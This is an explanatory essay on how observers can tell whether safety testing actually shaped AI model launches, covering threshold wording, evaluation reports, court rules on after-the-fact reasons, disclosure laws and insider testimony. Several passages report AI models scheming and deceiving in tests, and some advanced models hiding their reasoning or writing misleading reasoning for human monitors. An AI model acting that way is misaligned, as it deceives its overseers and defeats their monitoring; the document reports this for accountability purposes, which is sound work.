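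Anthropic had another reason to rely less on simple cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new policy, got top marks on many of the company's most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied instead on performance trends and reports from its own staff, and acknowledged that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgment.

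Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused an uproar, but admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and defending the launch anyway probably won't. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

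That seems right, because a promise that informed people don't expect a company to keep is weak evidence of what it would have done. But under the old policy, if a model had crossed a high threshold and launched on schedule without the required protections, an observer could have said that Anthropic had either broken its rule or invoked the exception. Now the same launch may comply with the policy, so the observer has to judge the reasons Anthropic gives for it.

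Mythos is unlikely to have been the original reason for Anthropic's new policy, because the revision's main author had been pushing for it for about a year. But Anthropic released the policy on the same day that its staff received the first early version of Mythos, and signs during training had already suggested that the model would be very capable. The public record doesn't rule out that Mythos affected the policy's final wording or release date.

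Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how its wording is interpreted, as happened with Mythos. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" moderately resourced groups, backed by experts, to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, Mythos and many other models had already crossed this threshold, because they make such people more productive in general. The company said it had meant something stronger, like the help a group would get from constant access to a world-leading expert. Mythos did not meet that standard, and Anthropic said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match.

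A skeptic could say Anthropic moved the threshold after the model had crossed it. But Anthropic disclosed the reinterpretation, and an earlier version of the policy had set a similarly high bar, comparing the help required to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The threshold still isn't measurable enough to be strong evidence that a test decided the launch, because two careful readers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

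### Do the reports say what would have changed the decision?

A framework usually states its thresholds in general terms, so an observer needs the system card to explain what those thresholds mean for particular tests. But Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why the results indicated safety or what results would have changed the company's mind.

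OpenAI, for example, judged that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices make biological weapons but hadn't reached that point. The model did well on all four biology tests OpenAI reported, and on three of them it matched or beat human experts. It is hard to guess what scores OpenAI would have considered unacceptable. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on biology and shared results from six multiple-choice tests, without any human scores for comparison. OpenAI also cleared its models on hacking because they didn't solve enough professional-level challenges, although one model, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them.

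Anthropic seems to have changed how it used one biology benchmark between models. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that scores had become too high for the test to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic didn't repeat this warning and simply reported that they were below the threshold.

A limit also means little unless the company has fixed the scoring method. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then allowed the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The first score would have fallen below a threshold of 0.5 and the second above it. When outside researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought the model still wasn't dangerous, but that Meta's reasons for saying so were wrong.

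Companies have some excuse for being vague. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it worried about most to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. That would justify withholding the contents of a test, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the score that would have caused concern. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard, also recommended more transparency where companies still disclosed little.

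The 2026 reports are better in places. The indicative thresholds in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra address part of the criticism by showing readers which scores would have raised concern, but they don't show which scores would have changed the launch.

Anthropic's card for Mythos improved in a different way. It names the standard it was testing for and compares the model with people. When the company asked for plans for a catastrophic biological attack, experts could produce largely feasible ones, while every plan from the model or from the biology PhDs in the trial had a critical flaw. A reader can infer that a plan without such a flaw would have caused serious concern. But in another test, of designing biological sequences, Mythos nearly matched leading experts, and Anthropic still concluded that it hadn't crossed the threshold. The card explains the company's reasoning much better than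 the reports of 2025 did, but its conclusion doesn't depend on a particular score. Two cards from two companies are too few to show that the whole industry has improved.

### Influence without a threshold

Most launches cross no threshold, and this is only weak evidence that testing merely approved them afterwards. Suppose that testing influenced 20% of launches, and that 80% of those crossed no threshold, compared with 95% of the launches it only approved. Learning that a model crossed no threshold would then lower the chance that testing influenced its launch from 20% to about 17%.

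A threshold can change what a company does even if no model ever reaches it, because developers prepare in advance. Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections partly because it expected to need them. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

Tests can also reveal problems that no threshold covers. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic's thresholds at the time concerned weapons and automated AI research, so Apollo's finding didn't trigger any of them. Anthropic released a later version, and a commenter on Lovely's article criticized the company for not asking Apollo to test that one too. Apollo's advice may well have led Anthropic to change the model, but we can't tell from Anthropic's safety framework whether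 it did.

OpenAI gave deception as one of its reasons for not launching GPT-6.1 Astra, although deception isn't one of the three areas in which its 2025 framework sets High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic says that its best-known restriction, the decision not to release Mythos to everyone, didn't come from its policy's requirements.

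## What do written records of the decision reveal?

A safety framework shows what a company promised to do in general. To learn what it did about a particular model, an observer needs records of the launch decision, such as launch plans, minutes and memos to the chief executive. Most of these never become public, but it still helps to know which ones to look for. Some would come close to settling whether testing shaped the launch, but the ones companies publish most readily are weak evidence.

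### Ranking the records

The table runs from the most valuable kind of record to the least.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and drafts from before the decision | What the company meant to do before it saw the result | Plans are often provisional |
| Minutes of the deciding meeting | Which results the leaders discussed, and what else they discussed | Somebody tidies them up afterwards |
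| Safety advisers' recommendation | What the advisers asked for before the leaders chose | The leaders may have ignored it, or wanted the same thing anyway |
| Dissents | Which alternative somebody seriously proposed | The dissenter may not know the leaders' real reasons |
| System card | Which results the company had, and how it justifies the launch | The company writes it for the public |
| Later essays and interviews | How the people involved explain the launch now | They know how it turned out |

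This is only the usual order, and a precise dissent is worth more than vague minutes.

Early plans are the most useful records because a test's influence depends on what would have happened without the result, and a plan written beforehand is the closest record of that. Suppose a draft dated September 1 schedules a general release for October 6. On September 10 a hacking test goes badly, and a draft dated September 14 limits the release to a few partners. Those two drafts would be better evidence of the test's influence than an essay about the launch. The leaked Mythos announcement is weaker evidence because it described a cautious release that Anthropic then carried out, and no earlier draft with a different plan has surfaced.

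A recommendation has to be read together with what the leaders did next. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asked for a delay, that is evidence that testing influenced the launch only if the leaders then delayed it. If the group approved the launch and it went ahead, you can't tell from the record whether testing shaped the decision, unless the approval came with conditions that somebody then had to meet.

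Written dissents are useful evidence because they can damage the writer's career, so people rarely write them without a serious reason. A good one also names a specific finding and a specific alternative. If leaders overruled the dissent, that finding wasn't enough to change their minds, though a worse one might have been.

Records from before the outcome are better evidence than later accounts, mainly because the people who wrote them couldn't adjust their account to fit the outcome. Someone writing after the launch knows which tests went badly, how the launch went and what the critics said, and can honestly misremember. In an invented example, a launch has slipped, and an observer sees a 20% chance that a test caused the delay. An executive then publishes an essay crediting the test. Such an essay might appear in 90% of cases where the test was the cause and in 60% of the others, since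 the company has to give some reason and safety is a flattering one. The essay therefore raises the chance only from 20% to 27%. A pair of dated drafts like the ones above might turn up in 40% of cases where the test was the cause and in 4% of the others, so finding them instead of the essay would raise the chance from 20% to 71%.

Accounts written after the decision are more convincing when they embarrass whoever wrote them. Anthropic reported that its 24-hour review of Mythos missed the model's most worrying behavior, and the company had little obvious reason to make that up.

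### How courts treat late explanations

American courts have dealt with this problem for decades, because government agencies also explain their decisions after the fact. Judges ask whether an agency committed itself too early and whether the reason it gives in court is the reason it had when it made the decision.

The basic rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers of a utility company profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. It said earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court ruled that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider that argument because the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order.

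For an AI developer, the *Chenery* rule would mean judging a launch by the reasons the company recorded at the time, and disregarding any better reasons that somebody thought of later.

But the Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result for the new reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. So showing that a company gave a bad reason for a launch doesn't show that it would otherwise have acted differently.

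*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a highway that the Secretary of Transportation had approved through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and the Secretary had issued no findings on the point. When local residents sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalizations and told the lower court to examine the full record that the Secretary had when making the decision. If that record didn't explain the decision, the judge could question the officials, although courts normally avoid this. (The highway never did cross the park.)

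The equivalent demand on a developer would be to hand over the whole file its leaders had when they made their decision, including the evidence against it, rather than only a system card.

The Supreme Court explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that an agency may later expand on its original reason for a decision, but can't add new reasons without making a new decision. Similarly, an executive's essay deserves more weight if it fills in the details of a reason the company gave on launch day than if it introduces a reason nobody had mentioned.

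The most extreme example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's letter was dated three months before his announcement, so on paper the request came before the decision.

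The litigation then produced more than 12,000 further pages. They showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office, that staff had looked for another department willing to ask for it, and that Ross had then approached the Attorney General in person. The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question.

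So a reason can be sensible, written down before the decision, and still be a pretext. Applying this test to GPT-6.1 Astra would mean finding out whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to drop the October launch before the findings about deception came in, and whether the safety team raised those findings or the leaders went looking for them. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's reason was contrived, but nothing public would have suggested that the reason in the census case was contrived either, if the letter had been the only evidence.

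The Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, much as a company can delay a launch for both commercial and safety reasons. It objected because the evidence didn't match the stated explanation at all.

These rules bind government agencies, and a judge can order an agency to produce its files. No court reviews an AI company's launch in this way, so an outsider mostly depends on what the company must disclose by law.

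### What developers have to disclose

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. By launch day, the company must also publish summaries of those assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps it took under the framework.

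A company doesn't have to publish its reasons for launching, its original plan, or which results would have changed that plan. The closest requirement is to summarize the "other steps" it took under its framework. If a company promises in its framework to get a written recommendation from a safety committee, its launch report should at least mention that step. Unfortunately, this rewards vague frameworks, because a company that promises fewer steps has less to report.

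The duty to publish a launch report also begins only at deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party for use. A company that cancels a model before then owes no report, even though cancellation is the most drastic effect a test can have. Access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it may be unclear whether the duty has begun when early customers are both testing a model and using it.

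SB 53 makes launch-day statements a little more believable because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban doesn't cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that invented a bioweapons finding to excuse a late launch would be taking a legal risk, though perhaps a small one, since amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

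The same amendments removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Developers now send summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the public can't obtain these through a records request. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator might still find it.

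New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's disclosure duties but requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million. The most promising clause lets a new state office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask companies for their reasons for a launch without another law.

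The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to addressing whether safety testing shaped a launch. Signatories must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before deciding whether to proceed, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

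In that report, the company has to justify its judgment that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also has to describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision. The conditions may not show which test results would have stopped the launch, because a company can list only later events, such as a new kind of jailbreak. The company may also write the report after deciding to launch.

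Another required part is a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examines this requirement. The specification could help a regulator judge whether the company regarded a finding about, say, deception as a defect or as normal behavior.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | What stays confidential |
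|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Summaries of assessments and results by launch day | Internal-use assessments and redacted passages |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with the Commission able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026 | At most a summary of the Model Report | The full Model Report |

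Supporters of the American approach acknowledge that disclosure is not enough. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims, and they say California still needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment. ARI, an advocacy group, argues more bluntly in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

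### Letting outsiders check

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits of whether AI developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted disclosure rules don't include them.

Illinois has since adopted the idea. Its governor signed a similar law on July 6, 2026, and yearly audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must describe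 any material departures from the law's requirements and the reasons for them. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report, while the full report and the auditor's notes are exempt from public records requests.

The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", including how far it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. The Act doesn't define "internal controls", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A broad reading would help a good deal, because a safety chief who can't move a launch date is a sign that safety testing only approved the launch afterwards.

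A company that always meant to launch could still pass such an audit, so a failed audit might be more informative. If the auditor found that the safety review took place two days after leaders approved the launch, the claim that the review shaped the approval would be very hard to defend.

Reporting standards work on the published results instead. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests is one example. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose another rule, which is that companies should publish results for a model both without its safeguards and with them. They set out four combinations:

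| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses dangerous requests | Likely safe to release, even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe on the company's own servers, with restrictions |
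| Dangerous | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a company publishes only the model's refusals, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but has good safeguards. Readers of such a record would also have missed the DNA-screening problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared only when SecureBio tested the model with the classifiers off.

Bowen and colleagues found in an early 2025 review that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI's system card for o1 did so in detail, while Meta summed up its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. Where full publication would be dangerous, the reviewers want companies to give the details to government bodies and at least tell the public whether the model crossed a threshold.

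Outsiders can also review a company's methods without running the tests themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticize it. The review took several weeks and changed the final fine-tuning process, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

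Publishing a list of rejected advice is rare and valuable because it comes close to publishing a dissent. The record of recommendations shows that the review changed the test, but not whether it changed the launch. OpenAI might have withheld the weights if the improved test had found serious danger, but the record doesn't show that it would have.

Outside reviewers may also be unable to tell the public what they advised. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the same post require testers to get its written approval before publishing work on unreleased models. In one excerpt, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets, so some testers may eventually be free to describe past launches.

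### A record that would answer the question

For a single launch, the most useful document would be a sealed statement that the company's leaders sign before testing begins. It would contain:

- the planned launch, including the date, the version, the customers and the safeguards
- the results that would change the plan, and what the company would do instead
- how likely the company thinks each of those results is
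- what staff already know from earlier snapshots
- the name of the person who will decide

For example, a company might plan a general release on October 14 and state that a score above 60% on a biology test would stop the launch, a score between 45% and 60% would limit it to trusted partners, and a lower score would not change the plan. It might put the chances of these three results at 5%, 15% and 80%.

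If the model scores 52% and the company releases it only to partners, the test very probably restricted the launch. If it scores 52% and everyone gets it, the company needs to explain why. If it scores 40% and only partners get it, the restriction had another cause, even if the launch post cites safety. If it scores 40% and launches as planned, readers still have to trust that the company would have acted on a score of 52%. A few launches in which the company kept an unwelcome promise would make that easier to believe.

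The statement should be sealed because a public one would reveal the launch date to rivals and might tempt staff to train the model to score just under the threshold. The company could leave a copy with a regulator or an evaluator. It could also publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from the document. Changing even one comma produces a different string, so when the company releases the statement after the launch, anyone can check that it is the original. The document should include a long random number, or a rival could guess likely dates and scores and compute hashes until one matched.

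A dishonest company could seal five different statements and open whichever one fits, so someone outside the company needs to keep a register with one statement per model, like a clinical trial registry. Plans can change for good reasons, so the company should be able to add dated amendments but not remove the original.

The rest of the file would record when each result reached the decision-maker, what the safety advisers recommended, who disagreed, and which other plans the leaders considered. On launch day, somebody would list every difference between the sealed plan and the actual launch, with a reason for each. Much of this probably already exists in companies' email and planning software, though not in one place.

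### Will people just write for the file?

If staff expect outsiders to read the minutes, they may keep them bland, settle difficult points by phone, or ask a lawyer to word the dissent. A company could end up with polished records and worse discussions, and the drafts and notes ranked highest would lose much of their value as evidence.

This is a serious drawback and a good reason not to publish everything. People have less reason to write for show if only an auditor will read their notes, or if the notes stay private for two years. The census case also suggests that faking a whole file is harder than it sounds. Officials there did arrange for a Justice Department letter to put in the file, but doing so took months of messages, which left a trail.

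A sealed statement of which test score would stop a launch is harder to fake than minutes, because the company has to sign it before knowing the result. Suppose a company secretly plans to launch regardless and names a score that each new model has a 15% chance of reaching. Over ten launches, there is an 80% chance that at least one model reaches it. The company would then have to hold back that model or openly break a signed promise.

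A company that is bluffing carefully would name a more extreme score. If each model has only a 1% chance of reaching it, there is about a 10% chance that the bluff will be exposed in ten launches. The company should therefore also have to record how likely it thinks each result is, and an outside expert should check whether a real model might reach the score. If the company records a 1% chance, readers can see that the test was never likely to affect the launch.

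Even a record written purely for show might do some good. If a leader names a stopping point in it, the safety team can quote the record when a model reaches that point.

Written records help little if leaders make the real decision in an unrecorded conversation. The lack of minutes then proves very little about whether testing shaped the launch, and an investigator has to ask the people who were there, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Overton Park*.

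## How much weight should insider testimony carry?

If a company's leaders made a launch decision in a conversation nobody recorded, the best remaining evidence is what the people involved remember. But an employee who tells a reporter that "the tests didn't matter" may have witnessed the decision or only heard about it from someone else.

### Questions for a witness

An investigator can learn a lot about an account by asking a few things about the person giving it:

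- Was the person in the room? Somebody who heard the chief executive postpone a launch can describe the order and the reason given. An engineer who saw a new date appear on the calendar knows only that the date changed.
- When did they learn it? If an employee first heard the reason for a delay from the launch post, the employee is only repeating the company.
- What do they gain or risk? A witness may own the company's shares, work for its rival or fear losing a job.
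- Does the account run against their interest? A head of safety who admits that the safety tests changed nothing is more convincing than one who says the tests saved the day.
- Is it independent of other accounts? Witnesses who learned something from the same person may all be repeating that person's mistake.
- Did they say it under oath? Lying then becomes a crime, and in a lawsuit the other side's lawyers usually get to ask questions too.

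The answers help an observer judge how much weight to give the account, mainly by showing how likely the witness would be to tell the same story if it were false.

### What OpenAI's insiders said about GPT-4

The best public examples of insider testimony come from OpenAI. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he returned within days. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has a competing AI company, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former directors and executives testified under oath.

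*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. It adds that Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gives a similar account. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that Toner had asked for the paperwork and found no approval for the most controversial features.

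Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman didn't tell the board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that GPT-4 went into use there before the safety board had reviewed it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

Another claim is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

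Altman testified that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto and Field, 2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit sour grapes, meant to slow its growth and help Musk's company (Fortune, 2026). Its lawyers also got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. In March 2024, OpenAI had announced that an outside law firm's review found that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's firing. These answers mostly concern Altman's character, Musk's motives and the firing, and don't establish what the safety committee had approved. The jury didn't decide that question, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

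### Applying the questions

| Witness | What the witness knew directly | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | What Altman told her about the lawyers, and what she heard from Kwon | Co-founded a rival startup |
| Toner | What Altman told the board, and the paperwork she asked for | Helped fire Altman, so has a reputation to defend |
| Shivon Zilis, a former director | That nobody told the board before ChatGPT launched | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
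| Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist | His own dealings with Altman | Runs a rival company but still owns a stake in OpenAI |
| Altman | What he said and what he meant by it | His job and reputation |

Murati is probably the best witness on GPT-4 Turbo, since she heard Altman's statement herself, checked it and described it under oath. Her startup gives her some reason to hurt OpenAI, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes a grudge a less likely explanation for her testimony.

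Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. Piedmont Exedra reports that he contended Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked an expert on nonprofit boards to assume this and say whether a board could accept it, so the expert's answer isn't evidence that it happened. The model could have gone through the review even if Altman was wrong about the lawyers' opinion.

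Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that Toner testified she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being very informed. Zilis said the whole board had complained about getting no notice. Zilis's ties to Musk are a reason for caution, and some of her answers in court differed slightly from her earlier deposition. But both women knew from their own experience that nobody had told them, so Toner's account corroborates Zilis's.

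The directors' testimony is good evidence that the board didn't supervise the ChatGPT launch. But because they didn't know the launch was coming, they can't say which test results the executives had considered, so their testimony is poor evidence of what led to the decision to launch.

If all the claims about GPT-4 are true, OpenAI's safety approvals in 2022 and 2023 were easier to avoid or misreport than its directors believed, and a review that leaders can avoid is less likely to influence a launch. We still wouldn't know whether a bad result would have stopped any of these features. The claims are also weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra because they concern events before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and even Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

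### Two accounts with one origin

The GPT-4 Turbo episode arguably has three witnesses. In a 52-page memo to three directors, Sutskever, like Murati, accused Altman of lying about the lawyers' opinion. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who received the memo, later testified that Altman had been dishonest about the model's launch.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the screenshots in that part of the memo had all come from Murati. He hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley had received the memo, so unless she had another source, all three accounts may largely depend on Murati's, and Kwon's own account would be better evidence than another repetition of Murati's.

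An invented example shows how much a shared origin matters. A reporter has two anonymous accounts that blame a launch delay on a bad test result. Both employees heard this from the same manager at a staff meeting. The manager had an 80% chance of giving that explanation if it was true and a 10% chance if it was false. Each employee had a 50% chance of repeating the explanation to the reporter if the manager gave it, and a 2% chance of reporting it through a misunderstanding if the manager didn't.

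An observer who starts with a 20% chance that the test caused the delay should then reason as follows:

| What the reporter has | Likely if the test caused the delay | Likely if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the test caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 40.4% | 6.8% | 5.9 | 60% |
| Two accounts from the same meeting | 20.0% | 2.5% | 7.9 | 66% |
| Two accounts from managers who reached their views separately | 16.3% | 0.5% | 35 | 90% |

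The extra account from the same meeting helps a little, because two employees are unlikely to have misunderstood in the same way. But even a hundred employees from that meeting couldn't raise the chance above 67%, because they could only establish what the manager said, not whether the manager was right.

At the trial, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. Together they should count for more than one witness, because some of them had their own experiences with Altman, but for less than seven independent witnesses, because they had worked together and exchanged stories.

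### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

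According to the sources, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

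This is good evidence of serious concern inside both companies. Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one unhappy employee, even if some of them attended the same meetings. It is much weaker evidence of how common the concern is. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think a model is too dangerous to release. If one in five of them talks to a reporter, and only one in a hundred of the others does, the reporter hears from 20 worried employees and 9 others. The worried employees are then 69% of the sources but only 10% of the staff. (These figures are invented, and the real share could be much higher.)

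The account is also weak evidence about launch decisions. It doesn't identify a launch that a test result stopped, or a date when leaders changed their plans. A company may hold back a powerful model because of its test results, because the model is expensive to run, or because it isn't finished. The fear about profits is a prediction of what executives will do, and employees could hold it even if those executives had acted on every test so far.

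The companies' replies don't show whether safety testing changed a launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This claim is more specific, but it concerns training and security, and the spokesperson didn't say which finding, if any, led to the delays.

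### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who leave a company unhappy have more reason to talk and fewer colleagues to offend. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, left for Anthropic in 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). He was joining a competitor, but he may have gone there because he believed what he said. His seniority gave him a good view of how OpenAI treated safety research, though not necessarily of why any one launch went ahead. The New Yorker investigation drew partly on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left to start AI companies (Semafor, 2026, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*).

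Other insiders stay quiet because of money and contracts. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It stopped in May 2024 after journalists exposed the practice. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and employees with valuable shares still have a reason not to damage the company. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI had grown in value since he left and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman therefore went against his financial interest in OpenAI, although it also suited him because he now runs a competitor.

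Executives, like anyone else, can honestly misremember why a launch was delayed. If a launch slipped in September because the app was unfinished and a safety test had gone badly, the chief executive may mainly remember the safety test by December, which is the more flattering reason and the one interviewers ask about.

Honest staff who were close to the events can also be wrong about why something happened. A tester knows what the model did and when the report went out, but may never learn what the chief executive would have done if the report had been different. This applies to the anonymous sources who described the rushed testing of GPT-4o and to those who blamed limited computing capacity for Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview.

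### What whistleblower laws protect

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect conversations with reporters, so it would not by itself have covered the people who spoke to Axios.

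An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) summarizes such risks as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the law counts serious injuries as well. Here is how that might apply to what an employee knows about a launch:

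| What the employee knows | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Leaders skipped a safety review that the company's published framework requires | Yes, as a violation |
| The company blamed a bioweapons test for a delay, knowing that a chip shortage had caused it | Probably, as a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk |
| The model could soon help somebody cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards don't work | Yes, as a specific danger |
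| Leaders followed the framework but would have launched whatever the tests found | Probably not |

The last row describes ratification, which isn't illegal in itself, so the law helps most where a company has made a clear promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this. An employee who knew that the safeguards were missing could have reported it as a suspected violation.

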